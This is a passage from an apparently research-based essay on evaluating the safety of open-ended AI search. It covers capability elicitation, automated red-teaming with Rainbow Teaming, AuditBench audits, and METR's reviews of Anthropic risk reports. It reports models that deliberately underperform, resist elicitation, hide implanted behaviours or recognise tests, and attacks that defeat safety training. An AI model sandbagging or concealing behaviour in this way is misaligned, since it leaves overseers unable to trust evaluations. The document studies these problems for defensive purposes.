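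In one task, the agent had to get another player onto a particular floor, and that player was programmed to stay close to the agent. The agent never succeeded at first, but after half an hour of extra training it reliably led the other player there. Evaluators relying on the first test would have reported that the agent could not lure another player to a chosen place, which would no longer have been true after the extra training.

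Further training can teach an agent a skill as well as reveal one it already had, so evaluators need to compare it with an untrained agent. If both agents learn the skill equally fast, it is probably easy to learn. But anyone deciding whether to release an agent also needs to know what a user could get it to do with half an hour of further training, whether or not it already had the skill.

This method works well on language models when someone can demonstrate the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues found that a few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to bring out a locked skill fully, and that training on one locked skill could unlock others. The method may be unreliable when good demonstrations are unavailable, for instance because the model is better at the task than any person. This is a serious gap for open-ended systems, whose most important skills may be ones nobody can demonstrate.

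*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) shows that eliciting a skill can be easier than detecting that a model is hiding it. One team built models that deliberately underperformed, and another tried to identify them under time pressure. The second team classified only one of five models correctly, and two of five once it could train them. Yet training on a single correct demonstration of the right task fully restored the hidden performance. A large improvement after training was a useful sign of hidden ability, but it risked false alarms.

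Reinforcement learning can draw out a capability without demonstrations, but only if the model at least occasionally does what earns the reward. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that models trained to avoid high-reward actions on chosen tasks could resist this kind of elicitation while still doing well on other tasks. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models to resist, the result shows that such resistance is possible but doesn't show that it is common.

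### Letting one model invent tasks for another

Probes and further training both depend on somebody suspecting a particular skill. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, let a language model do the suspecting. One model, the scientist, invents tasks for another, the subject, in a loop:

1. The scientist sees a random sample from an archive of earlier tasks, which begins with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
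2. It writes a new family of tasks as a program, with instructions and a scoring method, then checks its work and adjusts the difficulty.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new.
4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. The system records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

With GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, as both scientist and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups, at about 10 cents a task. The filter was still accepting about a fifth of proposals as new at the end, so the search was not exhausted. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as scientist and the same subject, the search produced 2,873 tasks in 46 groups. The number of tasks discovered therefore depends heavily on which model is the scientist, and Lu and colleagues recommend using several.

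People in a survey judged 92.2% of the GPT-4o tasks to be clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed fairly well with human judgments (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The automatic judge was slightly too generous, and it agreed with people less on very difficult tasks, where an unexpected skill would matter most.

Some of the published examples also need to be interpreted carefully. In one apparent failure, GPT-4o had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalize each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" in place, but a program that followed the instructions literally would give the same answer, because the second step had already capitalized the word. In an apparent success, GPT-4o had to identify a solid from three views. The front and side views showed a block with a triangular top, but the answer described a plain pyramid and gave its height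 first as 3 units and then as 5. A more convincing success is a 17-clue version of Einstein's riddle, which the researchers could not find online.

The novelty filter also compares tasks only with the archive, so it can pass a skill that developers expected. People still have to pick out the surprising skills. These experiments covered only single exchanges in text. To test the chase agent, a scientist model would have to write playable levels and check what happened in them.

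### Searching a grid of possible failures

*Red teaming* means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) automated this with quality-diversity search, which looks for many different solutions that are each good of their kind. Its archive is a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles.

In each round, the system takes a prompt from the archive and picks a different square, favouring those where its attacks are still weak. One language model rewrites the prompt to fit that square, the target model answers it, and a judge compares the answer with the one from the square's current prompt. The system keeps whichever prompt led to the less safe answer in that square. An attack from one square can thus be the starting point for an attack in another, and the search did worse when Samvelyan and colleagues prevented it from building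 on old prompts or moving between squares.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 stored prompts worked against two Llama models, and 98% worked against two less robust models. GPT-4 judged which attacks had worked. Its judgments matched people's 81% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (83%). Later work, such as *RainbowPlus* (2025), has extended the method.

This search mostly shows that safety training can fail in many ways, and shows less about what a model can do. It also can't add a category that its designers left out. A full grid means that the search found attacks for all 100 combinations, but a danger outside those combinations wouldn't appear even as an empty square.

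Testing game-playing agents requires a grid of situations instead of prompts. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) used quality-diversity methods to search for settings that expose weaknesses in agents that play simulated football. The search is practical for unfamiliar kinds of network because it doesn't require access to the agents' internals.

### Looking inside, and automating the search

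In principle, a skill could show up in an agent's internal activity before anyone sees the agent use it. In XLand, however, the researchers had designed the agent's network, so they knew which part handled memory and which handled the goal. They also chose in advance which properties to look for, such as whether the agent was holding an object.

An open-ended search might produce networks with their own parts and learning rules. Ecoffet and colleagues note that existing interpretability methods often fit particular architectures and need manual analysis, and that neuroscientists still do not fully understand the brain, which evolution produced. If a search keeps producing new architectures, researchers would have to start over each time unless they had methods that adapt to unfamiliar networks automatically. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that developing such methods is hard to state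 as a precise machine-learning problem, and suggest first trying current methods on the agents that open-ended searches already produce.

Automated investigators can now combine such methods with conversation. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how well this works on 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to confess it. A language-model agent questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

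With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used another model to write varied openings for a text and collected the target's continuations, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the network's internals did less well overall, although some helped a great deal in particular cases. In one set of models, the investigator detected a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs without such tools, in 8 with a tool that breaks internal activity into interpretable features, and in 14 with a model that describes the activity in words.

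Investigators often failed even when they had good evidence. One was examining a model that hid fake solutions to programming problems. An internal tool pointed to the format of programming tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding. Other evidence distracted investigators. Petri, an automated auditor, supplied summaries of conversations designed to expose misconduct. Investigators that read these summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without them, and their overall success rate fell to 30.9%.

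AuditBench has an answer key because it tests for implanted behaviours. There is no key for an unplanned capability, so people would have to check all ten guesses and could not tell whether the right one was missing. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that implanted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely in training.

*ANCHOR* (2026) extends automated auditing from models to agents that act through a computer's command line. Its auditor plays a malicious user, because existing auditors often refuse that role or fail to get the target to do harmful work, which makes the target look safer than it is. An auditor's refusal can thus be another reason a test fails to reveal a skill.

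### A suspected door-blocker

Suppose the developers of the chase agent see boxes in doorways in a few recordings. Each method would help them in a different way.

| Method | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Watching runs | Boxes that end up in doorways during a chase | A skill the agent rarely needs, or the difference between skill and luck |
| Hand-written probe | Whether the agent blocks a door when that is the only escape | A skill tied to conditions that the probe lacks |
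| Brief further training | Whether it learns door-blocking faster than a fresh agent | Whether it would block doors without the training |
| Tasks invented by a model | Related skills nobody suspected, such as locking the pursuer in | Anything the scientist doesn't think of or can't score |
| Quality-diversity search | The layouts and pursuer speeds at which it blocks doors most | Conditions that are not on the grid |
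| Internal analysis | Whether the network registers that a doorway is blocked | Whether the agent can bring that about |

An easy first step would be to count how often boxes end up in doorways. If this happens in 12% of chases but only 2% of otherwise identical games with a motionless pursuer, being chased affects where the boxes end up. The agent might still just be shoving them aside as it flees. To test whether it is trying to block the pursuer, the developers could give it two exits, with the pursuer behind one of them, and see which exit it blocks.

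They could then change one condition at a time. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (2023) automates this. In its example, a robot can move a vehicle only when it has charge, and the method learns this by having the robot try with and without charge. For the chase agent, the conditions might be a box within reach, a pursuer in sight and a doorway narrow enough to block. The results would describe when the agent can block doors, which is more useful for safety than a yes or no, but they would apply only to the checkpoint tested.

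If the agent never blocks a door in these tests, the developers could train it for half an hour with a reward for blocking doors. They could give the same training to a fresh agent and to one that has trained for as long as the original on chase games without boxes. The second is a better comparison because it already knows how to run, turn and find its way. If the original agent learns to block doors much faster than both, its experience with boxes probably gave it part of the skill.

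If nobody had noticed the boxes and become suspicious, the developers would have had no reason to build the probe, reward door-blocking or look for blocked doorways in the network. A model that invents tasks might still have revealed the skill, but only if one of its tasks gave the agent a door and something to put in front of it.

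## Keeping safety evaluation valid while the tasks keep changing

A door-blocking test evaluates one checkpoint of the chase agent. Suppose that checkpoint traps nobody in 3,000 test chases, and the developers judge it safe. Training continues overnight, and the generator starts making buildings with sliding doors. By morning the agent has a new policy and faces levels unlike any in the tests, so the developers' judgment may no longer hold.

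### When a verdict expires

Sheth and colleagues express the problem as a formula. Write R(t, A) for the harm that an observer expects from an output A, given everything the observer has seen up to time t. The observer accepts A as safe if R(t, A) is no higher than a threshold ε. Safety certification fails over time if there are two outputs after t, first A and then B, for which

R(t, A) ≤ ε and R(t, B) > ε.

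One output is within the limit and a later one exceeds it. A second formula treats alignment the same way, but uses a measure of misalignment instead of harm.

These definitions do not establish whether open-ended systems will fail in this way, or how often. An ordinary kitchen robot meets the first definition if it is scheduled to stir soup today and carve meat near children tomorrow.

The formula also leaves out the most worrying case, in which a verdict becomes outdated because the observer accepts B at time t but later judges it too dangerous, so that R(t, B) ≤ ε but R(s, B) > ε at some later time s. Both estimates in the formula are made at time t, so it covers only cases where the observer already expects B to be too dangerous and could stop the run before B appears.

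A well-calibrated observer has some protection against this. If they expected their estimate for B to rise, they would raise it now, so the later estimate must equal the present one on average. Harm cannot be negative, so an estimate that is at most ε today has no more than a one-in-ten chance of being 10ε or more at any given later time. But it is hard to be well calibrated about a system that keeps doing new things.

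The threshold also applies to each output separately. If it allows each output a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious accident, a run with ten million outputs could cause ten such accidents on average, even though every output passed.

### What 3,000 clean tests guarantee

An agent with failure rate p passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If it passes all n, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is about 3/n, provided the tasks come from a fixed distribution. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 0.1%.

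Suppose that 5% of the probability then moves to tasks of an untested kind, such as ones with sliding doors. The agent might fail all of these, so the upper bound on its failure rate becomes 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 5.1%. Another million tests of the old kind could not bring the bound below 5%, because they provide no information about the new tasks. The actual failure rate may be much lower, since the agent may handle sliding doors well.

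Further evidence or assumptions can bring the ceiling down.

| What the developers know, besides the 3,000 clean tests | Bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5% of tasks are now of an untested kind | 5.1% |
| The agent also passed 300 tests drawn from that new 5% | 0.18% |
| No task is more than five times as common as it was in testing | 0.5% |
| The tasks are the same, but a new checkpoint acts differently in at most 1% of attempts | 1.1% |

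Testing the new tasks helps most, even after allowing for the chance of error in both sets of tests. However, it only covers tasks the generator makes today, because next month's can't be sampled yet. The limit on how common a task can become assumes that no wholly new tasks appear, which is a strong assumption when the generator is meant to invent them. The last row matters in any run where training continues. Without some link between the two checkpoints, tests of the old one put no limit on how often the new one fails.

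An agent can behave differently on similar tasks. In CoinRun, moving the coin left the jumps and enemies as they were, but the agent went from collecting the coin to running past it. Stooke and colleagues proved that a small change to a player's goal in XLand can only slightly change how competitive a game is, but their proof covers the games and not the behavior of the agents that play them.

The tests may also be less independent than they look. For example, 3,000 POET levels descended from 30 ancestors could miss the same failures. If they count as only 30 independent tests, the bound is about 10%.

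### XLand's moving yardstick

In XLand the training tasks, the agents and their opponents all kept changing, so Stooke and colleagues measured progress on a set of test tasks kept out of training. They made these 11,746 tasks by combining 1,678 pairs of worlds and games with each of seven co-players. To compare agents during training, they used a separate validation set that excluded any world or game too similar to those in the test set. They also wrote 42 tasks by hand.

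Raw scores were hard to compare because some games offer far more reward than others. The researchers therefore divided each score by an estimate of the best achievable score, which they took from the strongest mixture of agents trained so far.

Stooke and colleagues also avoided averages. An agent that scores 100% on 95 tasks and zero on five has the same average as one that scores 95% on all 100. Comparing their worst scores would separate these two agents, but worst scores can't show progress if even one task is impossible. The researchers instead recorded each agent's normalized score at every percentile from the 0th (its lowest score) to the 50th (its median), 51 numbers in all. They counted one agent as better than another only if it scored at least as high on all 51 and higher on at least one.

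The final agent earned some reward on 95% of the test tasks. Relative to the standard set by older agents, it scored 82% at the 10th percentile and 112% at the median. The researchers judged the tasks on which it scored nothing to be impossible, for example because they required it to make another player hold an object. Such judgments can also become outdated. The researchers had listed placing another player on a chosen floor as impossible, but brief extra training taught the agent to do it with a player that stayed close.

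During training, the best agent of each generation joined the validation set as a co-player and helped set the new standard for a good score. This kept up the pressure to improve, but it would mislead a safety assessor. Suppose an agent can keep others off a platform for 200 steps when the best agent so far manages 250. A generation later, the figures are 400 and 500. The normalized score is 80% both times, although the agent can now keep others away for twice as long.

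Stooke and colleagues avoided this in their published results by using the same test set and co-players for every generation. Even so, the percentiles leave out much that matters for safety:

- They stop at the median, so a leap in skill on games the agent already played well can leave all 51 numbers unchanged. A dangerous speciality could develop there.
- Sorting the scores discards which task each one came from. An agent can improve on one task and get worse on another without any visible change.
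- More than 1,100 test tasks lie below the 10th percentile, and a good score at that percentile is compatible with complete failure on nearly all of them.

The researchers wanted to measure general capability, so focusing on the weaker half of the results makes sense. A safety assessor would also need the raw result for each task, a record of what the agent did besides earning reward, and some tests that never change.

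### Testing again at intervals

The simplest remedy for an outdated safety result is to repeat the tests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that established risk standards already treat monitoring and review as ongoing, although most AI-specific standards predate today's general-purpose models.

Repeating the tests in a simulator can take little compute. An XLand agent trained on about 50,000 steps a second, and an episode lasts 900 steps. Attempting each of the 11,746 test tasks once therefore takes about as many steps as three and a half minutes of training.

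Deciding how often to test is harder. Suppose the agent is frozen, the mix of tasks shifts by at most 0.1% a day, and the developers will accept an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. A verdict based on 3,000 tests without a failure then lasts nine days. An agent that is still learning can change much faster. The XLand agent's brief extra training took 100 million steps, which is about half an hour of training at its normal speed. A daily test could therefore come long after a new skill had appeared.

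Developers could instead test whenever the agent's general score rises by a set amount, which concentrates the tests in periods of rapid improvement. But this trigger could have missed the new strategies in hide-and-seek.

Repeated testing also makes at least one wrong verdict more likely. If each verdict has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 20 independent verdicts is about 64%. Developers can correct for this by allowing the k-th verdict an error probability of only 5%/(k(k + 1)), because these probabilities add up to no more than 5% however long the run lasts. Keeping the bound at 0.1% then takes about 3,700 clean tests at the first checkpoint, 9,000 at the twentieth and 16,800 at the thousandth.

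The number of tests therefore grows slowly, even for an endless series of checkpoints. This counts against the claim that evaluation cannot keep pace, at least where tests are automatic and need few resources. The calculation assumes that each checkpoint gets fresh tests drawn from the tasks it will face. It also fails if developers keep adjusting the agent until it passes, because this favours agents that exploit the tests.

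### Benchmarks that grow

The same tests become less informative as agents improve. In June, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) ran Anthropic's language model Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR concluded that setting a limit through testing alone would require more hard tasks. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

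Sheth and colleagues propose that benchmarks for open-ended systems should change in difficulty, environments or criteria as the systems change, but they don't report testing this. XLand's validation set is a working example of a growing benchmark, although it was meant to improve the agents, not to check their safety.

A growing benchmark makes results from different dates hard to compare. If an agent avoids harm in 98% of tests in March and 90% in June, it may have become more dangerous, or the June tests may be harder. Developers can find out by running the March checkpoint on the June tests, but they then have to store old checkpoints and retest them whenever the benchmark grows. Testing 50 checkpoints on 1,000 new tasks would require 50,000 extra attempts, though developers could reduce that number by retesting only a few checkpoints.

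Someone also has to write and check the new tasks. Automated Capability Discovery makes them easy to write, but its judge was less reliable on the hardest tasks, which are the ones most needed in a growing benchmark.

### A second simulator in place of reality

Moving an agent out of its training simulator changes all its tasks at once. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many of the near-term risks of open-ended search to come from this step, because the search is too expensive to run in the real world. Even testing the results there is laborious, since it takes a robot, a simulation of that robot, a physical copy of its surroundings and a way to measure its performance. With POET, someone would also have to keep building the new obstacle courses it generates.

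Ecoffet and colleagues suggest using a second simulator as a stand-in for reality. Researchers would train walkers in POET's usual simulator, then test them in one with different physical constants, such as gravity or friction, or in a more realistic physics engine. Changing the constants is easy, but rebuilding the courses in another engine takes considerable work. They acknowledge that such a test does not fully represent the move to reality, and they give no results.

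A failure in the second simulator would be more informative than a success. If a walker falls when friction drops slightly, its developers learn that it is fragile without breaking a robot. But a walker may pass and still fail on wet leaves if neither simulator includes them. Once developers train on the second simulator to correct the failures, it can no longer stand in for reality, and they need a third for the final test. The gap between simulation and reality is not always wide, as the Eurekaverse parkour robot showed.

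### Dated verdicts on language models

AI companies also face the problem of outdated safety results when they assess successive models. However, they assess language models and the software agents built on them, not agents trained in procedurally generated worlds. A language model also usually stays fixed for a time after its release, so assessors have a definite version to test. An open-ended training run may have no such pause.

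Companies have begun to state the date to which their safety verdicts apply. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low" risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by models deployed as of summer 2025. METR (2025) noted in its review that Anthropic also applied this verdict to future models within a specified scope. Extending the verdict in this way resembles assuming that a new checkpoint differs only slightly from the old one, and it avoids a full assessment of every model if the scope is narrow enough.

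Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers models up to July 15. One limitation it lists is that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, in which case an assessment of one model would be a poor guide to the next. Another is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, so their behaviour in tests may differ from their behaviour in use.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on October 20, 97 days after the report's coverage date. The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight", and they relied only on the internal version of the report. They agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training, so the support for their conclusion weakens as models improve.

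In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also agreed that the July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. By then, METR had published evaluations of two later releases.

Those evaluations came sooner because they covered less. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) again had ten business days, ran five tasks to judge the model's effect on AI research, and did not assess the model's alignment.

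Assessors who work inside a company could shorten the delay without settling for a less thorough test. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over their reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that closer access can make assessments more current, since it appeared on November 5, within days of the period it describes. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions.

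Faster reporting also does not solve the problem of measurement. Ajeya Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a few months.

### Testing only for dangerous capabilities

METR's narrow focus on AI research suggests how evaluation might keep pace with changing tasks. The supply of tasks may be endless, but there may be only a few ways to cause serious harm, and evaluators need to cover only those. If solving mazes is harmless, for example, they don't need to check every maze an agent might solve.

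A single missing skill can rule out a harm in many tasks. If the chase agent cannot move boxes, it cannot use a box to block a door in any building, including those the generator has not yet made. Evaluators could use a small set of levels to test at every checkpoint for the skills that a harm requires. The list of skills to test can grow much more slowly than the list of tasks.

The approach depends on knowing which skills are dangerous, so it offers little protection against unplanned ones. Developers also need tests hard enough to show that a skill is absent, and METR ran out of such tests with Mythos 5. Some harm requires no special skill. For example, the customer-service agent that gave away refunds used an ability it needed for its job.

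The reply works best while agents lack the dangerous capability. Once they have it, evaluators must find out when the agents would use it, which depends on the situations the agents encounter. A warehouse robot has to be able to move boxes, so its developers need to know whether it would ever leave one against the door of an occupied room, and a new floor plan could change the answer.

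## Whether safety constraints defeat the purpose of open-ended search

Developers who can't test every new agent thoroughly can restrict the search itself. For example, the developers of the chase agent could stop the generator from making levels with movable boxes, so that no agent learns to block a door with one. But they would also lose every other skill that begins with pushing a box. The general case against such restrictions runs as follows:

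1. Open-ended search reaches its most valuable results through stepping stones that do not resemble them.
2. Safety constraints remove some stepping stones.
3. Nobody can tell beforehand which stepping stones a valuable result will need.
4. Constraints therefore cost the search its reach, which was the reason for using it.

The claim about stepping stones comes from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who invented novelty search. Much of the evidence for the claim comes from a website called Picbreeder.

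### The skull on Picbreeder

Visitors to Picbreeder bred images much as people breed dogs. The site showed 15 images at a time, each drawn by a small neural network that computed a pixel's shade from its position. A visitor picked the most appealing ones, and the site produced mutated offspring. Visitors could publish their images for others to breed further. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) reports over 10,000 published images. It notes that the site had no overall goal, although a visitor might form one during a session. Stanley, one of the site's creators, started from an image that resembled an alien face and soon bred a car unintentionally. According to Lehman and colleagues, this surprise gave him the idea for novelty search.

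Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested what happens when such an image becomes the goal. They had the same algorithm evolve towards each of six Picbreeder images, with a computer selecting the images that most resembled the target. They ran it 20 times per target, for up to 30,000 generations of 150 images each.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that reached it, out of 20 |
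|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The 74 generations that led to the Skull contained about 1,100 images, whereas each failed run tried up to 4.5 million. The Skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, so a search for resemblance to a skull would have discarded them.

This is good evidence that resemblance to a goal can be a bad guide to reaching it, but it does not show that every directed method would fail to reach the Skull. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) cites later work on known Picbreeder images in which quality-diversity search helped and gradient descent worked well once people had set the network's structure.

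The experiment also does not show that undirected search would find the Skull a second time. People chose it as a target from among thousands of images after it had appeared. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that the algorithm has shown no tendency to produce it again. They suggest that Picbreeder's real achievement is its steady supply of interesting images. By that standard, a rule that blocked the Skull would have done little damage if other interesting images kept appearing. The loss would matter more to someone who needed a particular result, such as a treatment for one disease.

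Picbreeder's search was also heavily constrained. Most images that its networks can draw are uninterpretable blobs, according to *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), and users rejected these at every step. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that novelty search, which lacks such human judgement, becomes lost in unrestricted domains. The best-known example of open-ended discovery therefore depended on a strict filter, although its users filtered for taste rather than safety.

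### How many routes survive

How much a safety constraint hinders the search depends on how many routes lead to a result and how long they are. Suppose, for illustration, that k separate routes lead to a valuable result, each with L steps, and that a safety rule bans each step with probability 0.05, independently of the others. A single route survives with probability 0.95ᴸ, so at least one survives with probability 1 − (1 − 0.95ᴸ)ᵏ.

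| Separate routes (k) | Steps in each (L) | Chance that a route survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60% |
| 3 | 10 | 94% |
| 3 | 50 | 21% |
| 29 | 50 | 90% |

The same rule can thus do almost no harm to one search and ruin another. The argument against constraints is strongest for ambitious results at the end of long, rare routes, which are the results people most want from open-ended search.

Real routes also overlap. If the three ten-step routes share their first five steps, the chance that at least one survives falls from 94% to 76%. Bans are seldom independent, since a rule against boxes closes every route that uses boxes. But a search may find a way around a banned step, which the illustration leaves out.

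Developers will rarely know k or L, but they can still estimate how much a rule reduces what the search finds. They could fork a run into many copies, apply the rule in half of them, and compare the results of the two halves. This would measure the average loss even if developers don't know which stepping stones matter, at least for results that appear before the experiment ends.

The calculation also applies to harmful results, since they too can be reached by several routes. If three ten-step routes lead to a dangerous skill, a rule that bans steps at random leaves the skill within reach 94% of the time. Banning the dangerous skill itself works better, and the only other results it rules out are those that need the skill as a stepping stone. But if a dangerous skill looks nothing like its ancestors, developers may get no warning before it appears.

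### Where a constraint acts

Developers can constrain the tasks a search generates, the candidates it tries, the candidates it selects, or its criteria for what is interesting. These constraints differ in how much they hinder the search and in what they protect.

Removing boxes from the chase agent's levels is a constraint on tasks. It is easy to enforce and prevents the agent from practising with boxes, but also from learning harmless skills such as building a ramp.

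A constraint on candidates keeps an agent from running if a check predicts that it will do something dangerous. This matters when a single trial can do damage, for example on a real robot. Sheth and colleagues suggest limiting exploration to a small distance ε from behaviour already known to be safe. How much this restricts the search depends on where the unsafe behaviour lies as well as how much of it there is. If a strip of unsafe behaviour wider than ε separates the known safe region from a valuable one, the search can't cross it, even if the strip is a tiny share of all possible behaviour.

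A constraint on selection lets every agent run but prevents agents that trap the pursuer from becoming parents. This keeps known offenders out of the archive, but each has already acted once, which may not matter in a simulator.

The loosest constraint changes how the search scores interestingness. If blocked doors score low, the search will mostly explore other outcomes, but it can still produce an agent that blocks doors.

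### When a minimum standard helps

Most of the evidence concerns constraints on selection. Lehman and Stanley introduced minimal criteria novelty search in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010). It rewards novelty only among candidates that meet a minimum standard. In mazes with no outer walls, it did better than ordinary novelty search, which kept finding new places to go in the open space outside the maze.

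A minimum standard can also reduce variety. *Say "Sul Sul!" to SimSim, A Sims-Inspired Platform for Sandbox Game AI* (2020) used novelty search to design houses for a simulated world. The search found about 181 novel houses on average with no minimum standard and about 62 with either of two standards, even though one was twice as high as the other. However, the average quality was very low without a standard, so many of the extra houses were probably of little use.

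Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius (2015), in *Constrained Novelty Search*, made the most informative comparison. Their search designed maps for strategy games, and a map was valid only if every player's base had a clear path to all the other bases and resources. On the largest maps, only about 10 in a million random designs were valid. The researchers compared four methods, with 50 runs of each:

- Ordinary novelty search ignored the rule.
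- Minimal criteria novelty search gave invalid maps a score of zero.
- A third method kept invalid maps in a separate population and selected those closest to being valid.
- A fourth also kept invalid maps separate but selected the most novel ones.

In the last two methods, a map switched populations if it became valid or invalid. The table gives results for the largest maps when the search created new maps mainly by combining two parents. Diversity is the average share of squares on which two valid maps differ.

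| Treatment of invalid maps | Runs that found a valid map | Average generation of the first | Final diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 34 | 54 | 0 |
| Score of zero | 7 | 43 | 0.18 |
| Kept and steered towards validity | 50 | 9 | 0.36 |
| Kept and selected for novelty | 30 | 61 | 0.29 |

Giving invalid maps a score of zero worked badly because nearly every run began without a valid map. All candidates then had the same score, so the search was random until it found a valid one. Ordinary novelty search found valid maps more often but soon discarded them for more unusual invalid ones, so it usually ended with no valid maps. Steering invalid maps towards validity succeeded every time.

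The stepping-stone argument has some support, since invalid maps were useful ancestors of valid ones. But the problem was how the rule was enforced, because another method of enforcing the same rule searched much better. On the smallest maps, where about 3% of random designs were valid, scoring invalid maps as zero reduced diversity from 0.52 to 0.40. Keeping invalid maps and selecting for novelty restored diversity to 0.52, and these runs ended with an average of 49 valid maps, compared with 15 without the rule.

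The differences between methods also depend on how the search is set up. When the search changed one parent at a time instead of combining two, every method found a valid map in all 50 runs, and the three methods that enforced the rule reached similar diversity. Starting with one valid map also removed the initial random search. Safety researchers could often start with a safe agent in the same way, because an agent that does nothing is usually safe.

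Other methods avoid a harsh rule at the start. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) describes a version in which the minimum score starts at its lowest possible value and can only rise, so all early candidates qualify. In minimal criterion coevolution, which Jonathan Brant and Stanley introduced in 2017, the minimum standard drives the search. Mazes and agents evolve together. An agent can reproduce only if it solves a maze, and a maze can reproduce only if an agent solves it. Sheth and colleagues suggest building safety constraints into this method but do not report testing the idea.

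Researchers have also combined rules with quality-diversity search. *Talakat*, by Khalifa, Lee and colleagues, generates levels for games in which the player dodges huge numbers of projectiles. It adapts MAP-Elites, which stores the best solution found in each of many niches, to handle both feasible and infeasible levels.

These experiments mostly concern playability or basic competence, and safety is harder in three ways. A program can check exactly whether a path connects two bases, but a check for dangerous behaviour may be wrong. Steering candidates towards validity requires measuring how far they are from it, and "nearly safe" may be hard to define. The most successful method also has to build and examine candidates that break the rules, which is harmless when the candidate is a map but could be unacceptable when it is a working computer virus.

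Steering the search towards the border also favours candidates that barely pass. Liapis and colleagues note that the best designs often lie there, such as a cheap machine part whose risk of failure is close to the safety threshold. If the threshold is slightly wrong, the search could produce many unsafe parts.

### When a model decides what is interesting

Human visitors filtered Picbreeder's images by taste. Newer systems often use a *model of interestingness* instead, which stands in for human judgement of what is new and worthwhile. Sheth and colleagues warn that the model may not match people's preferences, so that a search produces results that are novel but uninformative or misleading. Even without a safety rule, such a model determines which stepping stones the search keeps.

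Earle and colleagues tested this by letting models that handle both images and text play Picbreeder. The model chose which published image to start from, picked parents for 20 generations, then published an image with a title. Other copies of the model rated the archive. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and the researchers ran each set-up six times.

With the standard settings, the archives filled with dozens of near-copies, especially of shapes like foxes and fishbones. The researchers used model-written captions to measure how widely the images varied in meaning. The model-driven archives scored 0.696, hardly better than random choices (0.692), while the human archive scored 0.730. However, the model produced more recognizable objects than random choice did.

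Much of the problem arose because the models kept choosing the same images as starting points. Replacing a quarter of the model's choices during breeding with random ones raised the spread to 0.717 without making the objects less recognizable. Giving the model a longer memory of its own choices often made the problem worse. When it could see ten earlier steps, it published many nearly identical soda cans. A newer version of the model also did worse than the older one, so these biases will not necessarily disappear as models improve.

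Using 1,000 personality descriptions raised the spread to 0.734, slightly above the human archive. But between 10% and 20% of the images were noisy patterns that people couldn't interpret. Earle and colleagues suspect that these work like adversarial images, which cause a model to detect something that isn't there. A search can therefore score well for variety by exploiting errors in the model that judges it.

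This suggests that a model of interestingness can narrow a search as much as an explicit rule, and in ways that are harder to notice. Developers can read a ban on boxes and estimate how much it limits the search, but they might discover a model's bias toward foxes only by looking through the archive. However, these results come from small images and provide little evidence about how well models choose tasks for agents.

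### Finding only what is wanted

Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark, *selective discovery*, that would directly measure the conflict between safety and creativity. The search must find good solutions in a list of wanted niches without ever finding good ones in a list of unwanted niches.

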